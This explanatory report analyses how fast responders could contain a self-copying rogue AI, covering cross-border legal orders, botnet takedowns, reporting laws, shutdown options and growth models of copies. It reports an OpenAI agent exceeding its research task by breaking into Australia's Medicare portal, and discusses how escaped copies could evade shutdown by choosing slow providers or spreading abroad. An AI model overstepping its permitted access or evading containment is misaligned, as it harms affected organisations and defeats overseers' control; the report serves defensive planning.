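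She could also ask a court in the hosting company's country for an emergency order. Microsoft did this in the United States against Waledac, a botnet that sent spam. On 22 February 2010, without warning the network's controllers, a federal court in Virginia ordered 277 domains they used (internet names such as example.com) to be cut off. Within three days, Microsoft reported that most of the hijacked computers had lost contact with the controllers. Preparing the case had taken months. A developer with good logs might need less time, but it would have to know which company to name and find a court with power over it.

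The slowest route is mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another for help with a criminal case. A prosecutor writes a request, and officials at the justice ministry check it and send it to the other country's ministry. Officials there check it against their own law and pass it to a local prosecutor, who may need a judge's order before approaching the provider. The evidence then travels back the same way. In 2014, the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, found that replies normally took 6 to 24 months. The European Commission puts the average at 10 months.

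### Orders for evidence

Each country in the Budapest Convention has a contact point, available day and night, that can avoid some of the delay by helping to get data preserved before a formal request arrives. The treaty provides for "immediate assistance" but sets no deadline in hours, and neither China nor Russia has joined.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which took effect on 18 August 2026, lets judicial authorities in one member state send an order for data directly to a provider's representative in another. It also covers foreign companies that offer services in the EU. The provider has ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency. An emergency must involve an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, including one from an attack on critical infrastructure, so a case of an AI quietly renting servers might not qualify.

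These evidence orders require a provider to hand over the customer's name, payment records or stored files, but not to shut down any machines, so the AI keeps running even if the provider complies within eight hours. The records could still help responders find accounts at other companies, and the order might prompt the provider to suspend the customer's account voluntarily.

| Route | Time | Result |
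|---|---|---|
| Provider acts under its own terms | Minutes, once someone decides | Machine off |
| Domestic court order | Days, plus preparation | Can include switching a machine off |
| Budapest Convention contact point | No fixed deadline | Data preserved |
| EU e-Evidence order | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Data handed over |
| Mutual legal assistance | 6 to 24 months | Evidence, sometimes including seized machines |

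EU law also has a much faster cross-border order, which requires the provider to act. Since 2022, an authority in any member state has been able to order a hosting company elsewhere in the EU to remove terrorist content within an hour. The rule applies to material such as text, images and recordings, not to running programs. Legislators could write a similar rule for rogue AI, but an authority would still have to find the machine before sending the order.

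### Conficker, 2008 to 2010

The Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Every day, all the infected computers generated the same new list of 250 domains and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of those domains to send new commands. Defenders who worked out the list could register the domains first.

Security companies had already tried this against another network, Srizbi, and kept its controllers out for about two weeks, until registering domains became too expensive.

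*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes the response from inside ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. A researcher whose firm was registering 500 Conficker domains a day at its own expense asked ICANN for help on 28 January 2009. On 3 February, ICANN staff met Microsoft, the FBI and the registries, which are the companies that manage endings such as .com and .org. The registries agreed to block the domains.

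The participants were partly lucky to meet so quickly. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, they were already due to attend a conference in Atlanta. By 12 February, 15 days after the request to ICANN and 83 days after the worm appeared, the group had registered every domain the worm would use over the next ten days. The group had worried about getting China's cooperation, but the Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday ended.

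The worm's author adapted within days. A version identified on 16 February could receive updates without contacting a domain. Another, found later that month, was set to choose from 50,000 domains a day starting on 1 April, across more than 100 national domain endings. Three companies had managed all five endings used by the first version, but the group now had to approach registries around the world.

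The Rendon Group reports that the working group had less than three weeks to organise this. ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with all the national registries. Some of its contact details were wrong, and one registry accused it of making threats. Other registries wanted a court order before blocking anything. Piscitello points out that waiting even one day for a court could hamper the response, because the worm produced a new list every day.

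Most registries cooperated. The group missed two domains in March, which allowed more computers to upgrade to the new version, but it blocked all the domains on 1 April. A week later, the author sent out another update through direct connections between infected computers, which no registry could block.

The group considered its main success to be keeping Conficker's author from controlling most of the infected computers. It failed to clean them, and in October 2009 about seven million still had the earlier versions or the February one. The same approach would have a serious limitation against a rogue AI, because Conficker needed instructions from its author to do much beyond spreading, whereas a copy of the AI with its own weights and harness could keep working without contacting anyone.

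### Operation Endgame

Police can seize the servers directly. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports that authorities from eight countries disabled 326 servers and 142 domains between 15 and 19 June 2026. The servers supported three services that criminals used to break into computers or steal data. Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, had brought the authorities together beforehand to plan the action, and Europol coordinated the police. Their cooperation under Operation Endgame began in 2022.

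| | Conficker Working Group | Operation Endgame, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 6 days from the request to ICANN to a joint plan; under 3 weeks for the worldwide extension | Cooperation since 2022; Eurojust gives no separate figure for this phase |
| Action | Daily blocking from February 2009 into 2010 | 5 days |
| Parties | ICANN, registries, Microsoft, security companies and researchers | Authorities in eight countries, Eurojust and Europol |
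| What survived | About 7 million infected computers in October 2009 | Eurojust gives no figure |

Earlier phases of Operation Endgame suggest that some of the criminals will return. The operation took down more than 100 servers and 2,000 domains in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). A year later, it pursued successor groups that had emerged since those takedowns (Securing Industry, *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*). That phase removed about 300 more servers, and Europol's director said that criminals "retool and reorganise" (Cyber Daily, *Europol-led operation takes down 300 malicious servers worldwide*, 2025). Another phase took down 1,025 servers, according to Eurojust.

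StealC, one of the three services disabled in June, also appears in another announcement on Operation Endgame's website. That announcement gives totals of 235 servers and 257 domains and lists different malware alongside StealC. If the two announcements describe separate actions, the first did not shut StealC down permanently.

Not every emergency would require years of preparation. Police investigating a criminal group want arrests and evidence for a trial, and they can choose when to act. Responders to an AI escape would mainly want to shut the machines down. As in a police operation, though, if providers acted one after another, the first suspension could warn copies elsewhere to move.

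### The Medicare portal

In 2026, even a warning took months to get from an American AI company to the Australian government. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent obtained some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

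The times below come from government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. They are in Australian time, so the break-in falls on 19 June.

| Event | Date and time | Since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks in | 19 June, about 04:00–05:00 | |
| OpenAI has documented the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September, 02:42 | At least 29 days |
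| Staff find the email | 11 September, 14:12 | 35.5 hours |
| Staff take the portal offline | 15 September, 18:00 | 4 days 4 hours |
| Prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute learn of it | 19 September | 4 days |

OpenAI sent the email to an address where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia had a round-the-clock security centre, but staff found the message during a daily check of that inbox. At the Palisade chain's pace, an AI could have made 39 hops in the 35.5 hours before anyone read it.

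The agency then spent four days confirming the flaw and deciding whether to take the portal offline. That might have been reasonable for an incident that OpenAI had described as over, but it would be dangerous if an AI were still using the machine. Most of the delay was at OpenAI, however, and the agency's whole response took only about 6% of the time between the break-in and the portal going offline.

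The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted more of the facts, and had learned that it was better to warn people with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that he agreed the break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. By then, the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

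On 18 September, the agency's security chief told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the incident without mutual agreement. Wanting to control an announcement is understandable, but it could delay a warning that other organisations need.

### Laws that require a report

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering. Existing reporting deadlines in Europe and some US states start when a company discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred, so they would not have shortened the weeks it took OpenAI to find this one.

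The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets more specific deadlines. Companies that have signed it should report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems.

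California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, so a developer might not have to report an escaped AI that had harmed nobody, unless the AI had deceived the developer in a way that substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

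Under these rules, developers report to public authorities, not to the company whose machines the AI is using, and the rules do not order providers to stop anything. The authority would have to pass on the warning, and it might have no legal power over a provider abroad. If a single copy doubled daily and found enough machines, it would become eight copies by New York's 72-hour deadline, 32 by the European code's five-day deadline and 32,768 by California's ordinary 15-day deadline. Developers can report sooner, and OpenAI now promises to notify affected organisations immediately.

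### The US–China channel

After their September 2026 summit, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' statements.

In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that day that officials still had to settle the channel's details. Trump also said he opposed "globalist" regulation of AI.

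As announced, the channel can only be used to pass on information. A Chinese official who received an American warning would still have to decide whether to act and then approach the Chinese provider, though the government's authority over technology companies could make the second step quick. China's fast cooperation against Conficker is encouraging, but that request was to block domain names, not to shut down a customer's computers based on a rival government's warning.

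The US government may also have little information to send over a hotline. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The voluntary White House accord that leading companies signed in September sets no reporting deadline either. China has stronger powers over its companies, but several agencies share responsibility for AI. Lee and Hedlin therefore think both governments need to get better information from their own companies before a hotline would be very useful.

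### Do borders favour the AI?

An agent can connect to a machine abroad as easily as to one in the same country. The Palisade chain reached three more countries in 2 hours 41 minutes, about a third of the time a European provider is given to answer one emergency evidence order. But if one company had owned all four machines, it could have shut them down without asking any government.

A few companies own much of the world's rented computing power. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon received 30% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. These shares cover all cloud computing, not just GPUs, and smaller companies that specialise in renting out GPUs may have a larger share of the GPU rental market.

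The machines are also concentrated geographically. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found about 75% of the computing power in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, so the true shares could differ. If the survey's figures are roughly right, American courts and companies could reach most of the hardware that the largest models need without help from another country.

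For smaller models, the remaining providers are a bigger problem. Suppose copies were spread across providers in proportion to Synergy's figures. With five copies, there would be a 90% chance that at least one was outside the three largest companies. With 100 copies, those companies could shut down about 63 by themselves. If the remaining 37 doubled once a day, they would number 100 again in about 34 hours.

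A rogue AI could also choose its providers, as Conficker's author chose domains that were harder to block. It might prefer a small company that asks new customers few questions and answers complaints slowly. But a model that needs 13 GPUs working together would have fewer such companies to choose from than one that fits on a single GPU. Spreading across countries therefore helps a small model more than a large one, and it helps most when the copies run on providers that are slow to act on a stranger's warning.

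## How fast could infrastructure be shut down, and at what cost?

An operator can stop one machine in seconds and disconnect a data centre in minutes, but nobody has a tested way to shut down the whole internet. Larger shutdowns take longer to approve because they do more harm if the alarm is false. A small, early shutdown is usually the best option, but it is only possible if people know which machines the AI is using.

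### From one process to the whole internet

The table lists the options in order of reach. A process is a single running program, and a region is a group of data centres that a provider runs in one area. The times are rough estimates, except in the Egyptian case.

| What people shut down | Who can do it | Time once they decide | What else stops | Time to restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One process | Whoever runs the machine | Seconds | Usually nothing | Seconds |
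| One machine | Its owner or the provider | Seconds to minutes | Other programs on it | Minutes |
| A data centre | Its operator, sometimes under a court order | Minutes, plus days for a court | Every customer's services there | Hours to days |
| A provider's region | The provider | Minutes to hours | Many businesses, some of them far away | Hours to days |
| A national network | A government, through its network companies | Under an hour in Egypt in 2011 | Most online services in the country | Hours |
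| The global internet | No single government or company | Unknown | Payments, public safety systems and much else | Unknown |

Most businesses can spare one machine for an hour, so an engineer on duty can often stop it without asking anyone. A developer can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though perhaps not for only some users. In 2026 the US government used export-control rules to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it had to disable the models for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*.

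A data centre's operator can disconnect it from outside networks, which keeps copies of an AI from leaving, or cut its power, which stops them running. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut an AI's electricity quickly. If the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Cutting grid power might not work anyway, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

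The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the US homeland security secretary order an AI company to limit or disable a system. Companies that defied an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The Indian Express's *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that the bill had stalled by September. The bill targets developers, so it would not cover a copy on another company's machine.

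A member of Britain's House of Lords proposed emergency powers to shut down data centres, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea of a kill switch, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That objection is reasonable for a model that people can reach from anywhere, but weak for a single escaped copy on a British machine. Colgan and colleagues instead criticise current proposals for settling who should decide to stop a system while neglecting how anyone would do it.

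Accidental outages give some idea of the disruption a deliberate shutdown could cause. In January 2026 a storm cut the power at one Oracle data centre over a weekend and disrupted TikTok in the United States. Oracle was still answering questions about the outage that Tuesday, and its explanation is in Reuters' *Oracle says data center outage causing issues faced by US TikTok users* (2026). In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's Northern Virginia region disrupted banks, games and messaging services around the world. Amazon fixed the original fault in about three hours but took about 15 to restore normal service. Railway's full recovery also took longer than the reversal of its mistaken suspension.

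Governments have shut down national networks before. In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government ordered the country's internet companies to disconnect, and most did within half an hour. The shutdown lasted five days. The OECD put the direct loss at $90 million or more, not counting the effects on other businesses. A country that relies on online payments and cloud software would lose far more today. During a shutdown, copies of an AI inside the country would keep running, and the people looking for them would lose their email and remote access.

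### RAND's three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the survival of the government. He considers a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and the release of specialised AI tools, but deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres.

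The electromagnetic pulse would come from nuclear weapons detonated high above the Earth. It produces sudden high voltages in wires, which can destroy connected electronics. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would create a strong enough field over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

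Even then, the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may be better shielded than most buildings. The pulse could damage the power grid more than the computers, leaving people less able to fight whatever remained of the AI. Other nuclear powers would probably see the detonations as the start of a war and might retaliate.

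Vermeer describes three ways to attempt an internet shutdown:

- The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that traffic follows. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and nearly all of them would have to act together.
- The 12 organisations that run the root servers of the domain name system, the internet's address directory, could switch them off. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer considers this more tractable. But many other machines store copies of the directory, and most lookups would keep working for about a day. At the Palisade chain's pace, an AI could make 26 hops in that time.
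- Engineers could disconnect the buildings where networks exchange traffic, and the undersea cables between continents. There are more than 1,000 such exchanges and over 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still work.

Vermeer doubts that any of this would stop a very capable AI, which could store numerical addresses or find other routes. His doubt is most convincing for short messages, such as instructions from one copy to another. Sending model weights takes much more capacity, so a partial shutdown that left only slow connections could considerably delay the spread of a large model, though without much effect on the copies already running. People would still have to find and remove those copies and, as Vermeer points out, coordinate the work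 without the internet.

His third option is to fight the AI with other AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto machines and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built them. A tightly controlled hunter might be too restricted to win, but giving it more freedom could make it a second rogue AI. The vermin could have a built-in off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

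Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide, so prevention and advance planning matter most. His analysis, which he calls preliminary, assumes an extreme opponent that can survive without human maintainers, so it provides little evidence that small shutdowns would fail. Where people can identify the machines involved, he says other responses, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region, would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse.

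### Choosing a response without knowing the attacker

Vermeer also helped to run an exercise on how officials might make such choices. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", beginning in spring 2025. Each two-hour run had a different group of 11 to 14 people. The 50 participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations.

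In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible, and the participants had to recommend a response. The second half was set a week later, after investigators had confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through systems worldwide and taking over factories.

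The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to deter or pre-empt further action, for example around Taiwan | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly in many countries | Essential partner |

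Sending forces towards Taiwan would make it very hard to ask China for help with its networks the same week. The participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

In every run, participants doubted that the United States could shut down robots, vehicles and industrial controls on a wide scale. They did not know which ones were most at risk, and wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug first. Some pointed out that the AI might have compromised the phone and internet connections they would need to organise a response.

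The exercise suggests that uncertainty about the attacker delays some decisions much more than others. Disconnecting a suspect data centre is sensible in all three cases in the table, so officials don't have to identify the attacker first. The exercise does not show how quickly real officials would act, because the organisers had decided in advance that the investigation would take a week.

### The price of a false alarm

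The more a shutdown costs, the surer people need to be that the alarm is real before they order it. Suppose a rogue AI would do $1 billion of damage if nobody stopped it, and any of the shutdowns below would stop it completely. On average, a shutdown is then worth ordering if the chance that the alarm is real is greater than the shutdown's cost divided by $1 billion. All the costs are invented.

| Shutdown | Assumed cost | Chance needed that the alarm is real | Who might have to approve it |
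|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | $1,000 | 1 in a million | The engineer on duty |
| One data centre | $5 million | 1 in 200 | A senior manager |
| A provider's region | $500 million | 1 in 2 | The chief executive |

Suppose monitoring software checks 1,000 data centres once a day and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks. That produces 365 false alarms a year. If there is one real escape a year and the software always catches it, one in 366 alarms is real.

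The engineer can therefore stop the suspect machine immediately. To shut down the data centre, a manager needs slightly better evidence, almost twice as likely in a real escape as in a false alarm. An unexplained transfer of a very large file might be enough. To shut down the region, the chief executive needs evidence 365 times as likely in a real escape as in a false alarm, such as a copy of the model recovered from a customer's machine. Finding that could take days.

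Shutting something down at every alarm would cost $366,000 a year for single machines, $1.8 billion for data centres and $183 billion for regions, all to prevent $1 billion of damage. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio similarly warns that proposed kill switches could themselves cause disruption and economic harm if triggered too aggressively or without clear standards.

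The real decision is harder than this in two ways. First, damage from a multiplying AI grows while people wait, so they need less evidence to justify a shutdown as time passes, but by the time they have enough, a small shutdown may no longer contain the AI. Second, a provider that disconnects a data centre loses money and customers that day, whereas an escape might mostly harm others. A provider that considered only its own losses would therefore wait for stronger evidence than the table shows is needed.

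### The outages of November 2026

It can take weeks to find out why a large system failed. Microsoft's email and office services broke down on Thursday 12 November 2026. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, halted takeoffs nationwide. Systems failed at United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase on Monday, then at Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency on Tuesday.

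On the Monday evening, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed technology expert blamed the failures on "super intelligence", theorizing that AI programs that rewrite their own code were overwhelming older systems. Mullin said this "kind of makes sense" but gave no evidence, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026). He also said he was 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) presented the expert's theory as Mullin's own conclusion.

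The organisations reported ordinary faults. Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix, JPMorgan Chase a software bug, and Apple a problem with an internal update. The Associated Press reports in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) that the government and most of the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as the cause of its failure.

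AI may still have played an indirect part in one case. In the same article, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, says the NSA's network failed after urgent repairs to PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP. If he is right, the NSA's staff broke their own network while fixing those flaws, and the failure was not an attack by a rogue AI.

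Some outside experts were not satisfied. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reported that Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common cause very unlikely but said nobody could rule it out. Marcus Rogers of Purdue University asked how a company that did not yet know the cause of a failure could know it was not a cyberattack. That was a fair question in the first few days, since even Mullin said on the day flights stopped that investigators had found no sign of a cyberattack or rogue AI but were not ruling anything out (Asianet Newsable's *DHS Chief Denies Cyberattack Behind Nationwide US FAA Ground Stop*).

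The FAA took 18 days to explain the failure. Four days after it happened, the transportation secretary said the root cause was still unclear. On 1 December, FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that a technician in Arkansas had installed a new router on a faulty fibre-optic line. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), this set off a flood of messages that disrupted radar and communications at 17 air traffic control centres.

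However, the FAA stopped the flights without waiting 18 days, because controllers were losing radar and radio signals at times. That was dangerous whatever the cause, and the agency had the authority to act. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. Departures resumed after more than four hours, but airlines needed much of the weekend to get planes and crews back into position. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026), citing Reuters figures, reports over 18,000 cancelled flights in three days and more than 1.5 million affected passengers.

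A rogue AI would be harder to respond to this way, because a copy running quietly on a rented machine disrupts nothing. Officials could see that the radar was failing, but they might have only a few log entries as evidence that an AI had escaped. Shutting down a whole region on that basis would need much more justification than stopping flights did.

### When a few data centres would be enough

Shutdown is much easier while the AI is still on a few machines that people can identify. Colgan and colleagues think cutting power would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on known hardware. This would work only if the operators cooperated or a court acted quickly, and if the AI did not already have working copies elsewhere.

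A large model is more likely to meet these conditions. Suppose there are eight copies of a 1,000 GB model, each needing 13 GPUs, in three data centres. The three operators could disconnect their sites at the same moment, so that no copy had time to move. They could then find the 104 GPUs, switch them off, and reconnect everyone else. At the assumed cost of $5 million per site, this would be worthwhile if the chance of a real escape were above 1.5%.

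If the operators missed a ninth copy at another provider, and the number of copies doubled daily, there would be eight again after three days. The shutdown would have gained three days, but the operators would have to repeat it, probably at different sites. Copies of a small model could be spread over many more sites, and disconnecting three data centres would stop only the copies inside them.

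## When does containment overtake copying?

Containment overtakes copying once people disable copies faster than new ones start. At the pace of the Palisade chain, with one attempt in three succeeding, the number of copies would double about every 2.2 hours, and responders would have to stop the average copy within about 3.1 hours of its start. If each attempt took a day because suitable machines were hard to find, responders would have three and a half days. These numbers are illustrative and don't forecast a real escape, because the success rates come from deliberately weak test machines.

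### How fast copies multiply

Suppose every copy keeps trying to make another. Let *c* be the time one attempt takes and *s* the chance that it succeeds. After one round of attempts, 100 copies have become 100 × (1 + *s*) on average, and the same multiplication happens in every later round. After time *t*, a single copy has therefore become

*N* = (1 + *s*)^(*t*/*c*)

copies. Setting *N* to 2 and solving for *t* gives the doubling time, *T*:

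*T* = *c* × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *s*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.69. If every attempt succeeded, *s* would be 1 and the population would double once per attempt.

Air and colleagues recorded three hops in 161 minutes, so *c* is about 54 minutes. At their best self-copying success rate, 33%, the doubling time is 2.2 hours, and one copy becomes about 2,100 in a day. At 6%, the rate they found for a larger model at its third hop, the doubling time is 10.6 hours, and one copy becomes five in a day and about 56,600 in a week. The larger model's file takes longer to move, so its true doubling time is probably longer.

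The 2,100 figure is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Rounding *c* up from 53.7 to 54 minutes lowers it to about 2,000, and using exactly one third instead of 33% raises it to about 2,250.

### Running out of machines

At the 33% rate, the formula gives more than 180 billion trillion copies after a week, which is impossible. Let *K* be the number of machines that could run a copy and that the AI could get into. As copies fill them, fewer attempts find a free one:

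copies added per hour = *r* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*)

The growth rate while machines are plentiful, *r*, is ln 2 ÷ *T*, or about 0.32 per hour in the faster case. The table sets *K* to 1,500, the earlier illustrative figure for a model that fits on one GPU.

| Success rate | Doubling time | Copies after a day, no limit | After a day, 1,500 machines | After a week, no limit | After a week, 1,500 machines |
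|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2.2 h | 2,100 | 880 | Impossible number | 1,500 |
| 6% | 10.6 h | 5 | 5 | 56,600 | 1,460 |

The limit on available machines makes almost no difference early on. After 12 hours, the faster population would have about 45 copies with or without it, so the limit would not give responders more time while there were few copies to stop.

### How quickly people must disable copies

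Let *L* be the average life of a copy, from when it starts running to when someone stops it. If responders are as likely to stop one copy as any other, they disable *N*/*L* copies an hour. The population shrinks when this is more than the *r* × *N* new copies that appear each hour, which happens when *L* is less than 1/*r*, or about 1.44 times the doubling time.

The same condition can be checked one round at a time. At a 33% success rate, 100 copies become 133 in one 54-minute round, so responders have to disable 33 of them, a quarter of the total, to keep the number at 100. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses this kind of balance to model populations of AI agents. In its basic model, the population grows only if the success rate multiplied by the number of agents each success adds is higher than the share of agents lost per round.

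| Length of an attempt | Success rate | Doubling time | Average life must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 min | 33% | 2.2 h | 3.1 h |
| 54 min | 6% | 10.6 h | 15 h |
| 24 h | 33% | 2.4 days | 3.5 days |
| 24 h | 6% | 12 days | 17 days |

The time in the last column has to cover the whole response delay, including the time before anyone notices the copy. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents within 2.4 days of the first exposure of its data. That would be fast enough if an attempt took a day, but far too slow if it took 54 minutes. Mandiant's ten-day median covers detection alone, so it would be short enough only in the slowest case. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how long an AI needs to find a suitable machine, which is the least studied part of the process.

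Removing copies too slowly to eliminate them can still hold down their number. In the fastest case, if the average copy lasts 6.3 hours, twice the limit, and the AI can retake cleaned machines, the population levels off at half of *K*, or 750 copies. *AgentWorm* (2026), which models attacks that spread from one AI agent to another, finds a similar steady state. It assumes that people or software clear 5% of infections in each cycle. At the attack success rates it measured, the share of infected agents would stay at 95% to 97% indefinitely.

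### A team that can disable 20 copies an hour

A human team can make only so many calls and shut down only so many machines in an hour, so the share of copies it disables will probably fall as the copies multiply. Suppose a team can disable 20 copies an hour. In the faster case, each copy adds about 0.32 copies an hour, so the team can only just keep up with 63 copies. One copy becomes 63 after 13 hours, and a team that starts later than that falls further behind. The table assumes that machines don't run out.

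| Team starts after | Copies by then | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 h | 13 | All disabled in 43 minutes |
| 12 h | 46 | All disabled in 4 h 7 min |
| 14 h | 87 | About 650 copies at hour 24 |
| 16 h | 164 | About 1,360 copies at hour 24 |

Doubling the team's capacity to 40 copies an hour would move the cutoff from 13 hours to about 15, a gain of one doubling time. A team ten times as large would gain only about seven hours. At the 6% success rate, the original team would have 3.7 days before it could no longer overtake the copying.

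A limited supply of machines would help a team that starts late. With 1,500 machines, the number of copies grows fastest when half the machines are filled, at about 120 copies an hour. A team that could disable more than 120 an hour would eventually eliminate the copies no matter when it started, as long as it could find them.

### The last copy

Suppose 100 copies remain and responders have a 99% chance of disabling each one. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To have a 95% chance of disabling them all, responders would need a 99.95% chance of disabling each one. A single survivor would become 100 copies again in about 14 hours at the 33% success rate, or in three days at 6%.

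The survivor might also fail to make another copy before someone stops it. The formulas above describe average growth, which can be misleading when there are only a few copies. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) therefore uses a branching process, in which each infected machine independently infects a random number of others. The paper shows that a worm is certain to die out only if that number averages one or less.

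Above that level, a small population still has a chance of dying out. If copies are made and stopped at constant rates, and each makes two others on average before it is stopped, a population that starts with one copy has a 50% chance of dying out. If it starts with ten, the chance is about one in 1,000. Reducing the population to a few copies is therefore worthwhile even if responders can't yet stop it from growing on average.

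Luck matters just as much at the start. With a 33% success rate, the first copy has a 30% chance of failing in its first three attempts to replicate. That would delay growth by 2.7 hours and leave about 900 copies after a day, on average, instead of 2,100.

### The *Internet Quarantine* simulations

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated how quickly defenders would have to react to contain a worm like Code Red. They placed 360,000 vulnerable machines among the internet's 4.3 billion addresses. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second and immediately infected any vulnerable machine it reached. In the ideal version, every uninfected machine began blocking each infection a set reaction time after it occurred.

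The researchers ran each setting at least 100 times and reported the 95th percentile, because a defence designed for the average outbreak would often fail. Without any defence, the worm reached 55% of vulnerable machines in four hours on average, and 80% at the 95th percentile.

The worm counted as contained if it infected no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines in 24 hours. Blocking infected machines one by one achieved this only if each block took effect within 20 minutes. An infected machine needed roughly that long to find a victim, since only one address in 11,900 belonged to a vulnerable machine. A filter that recognised the worm's code and blocked it everywhere worked if it was in place within two hours, because one update stopped all the infected machines at once.

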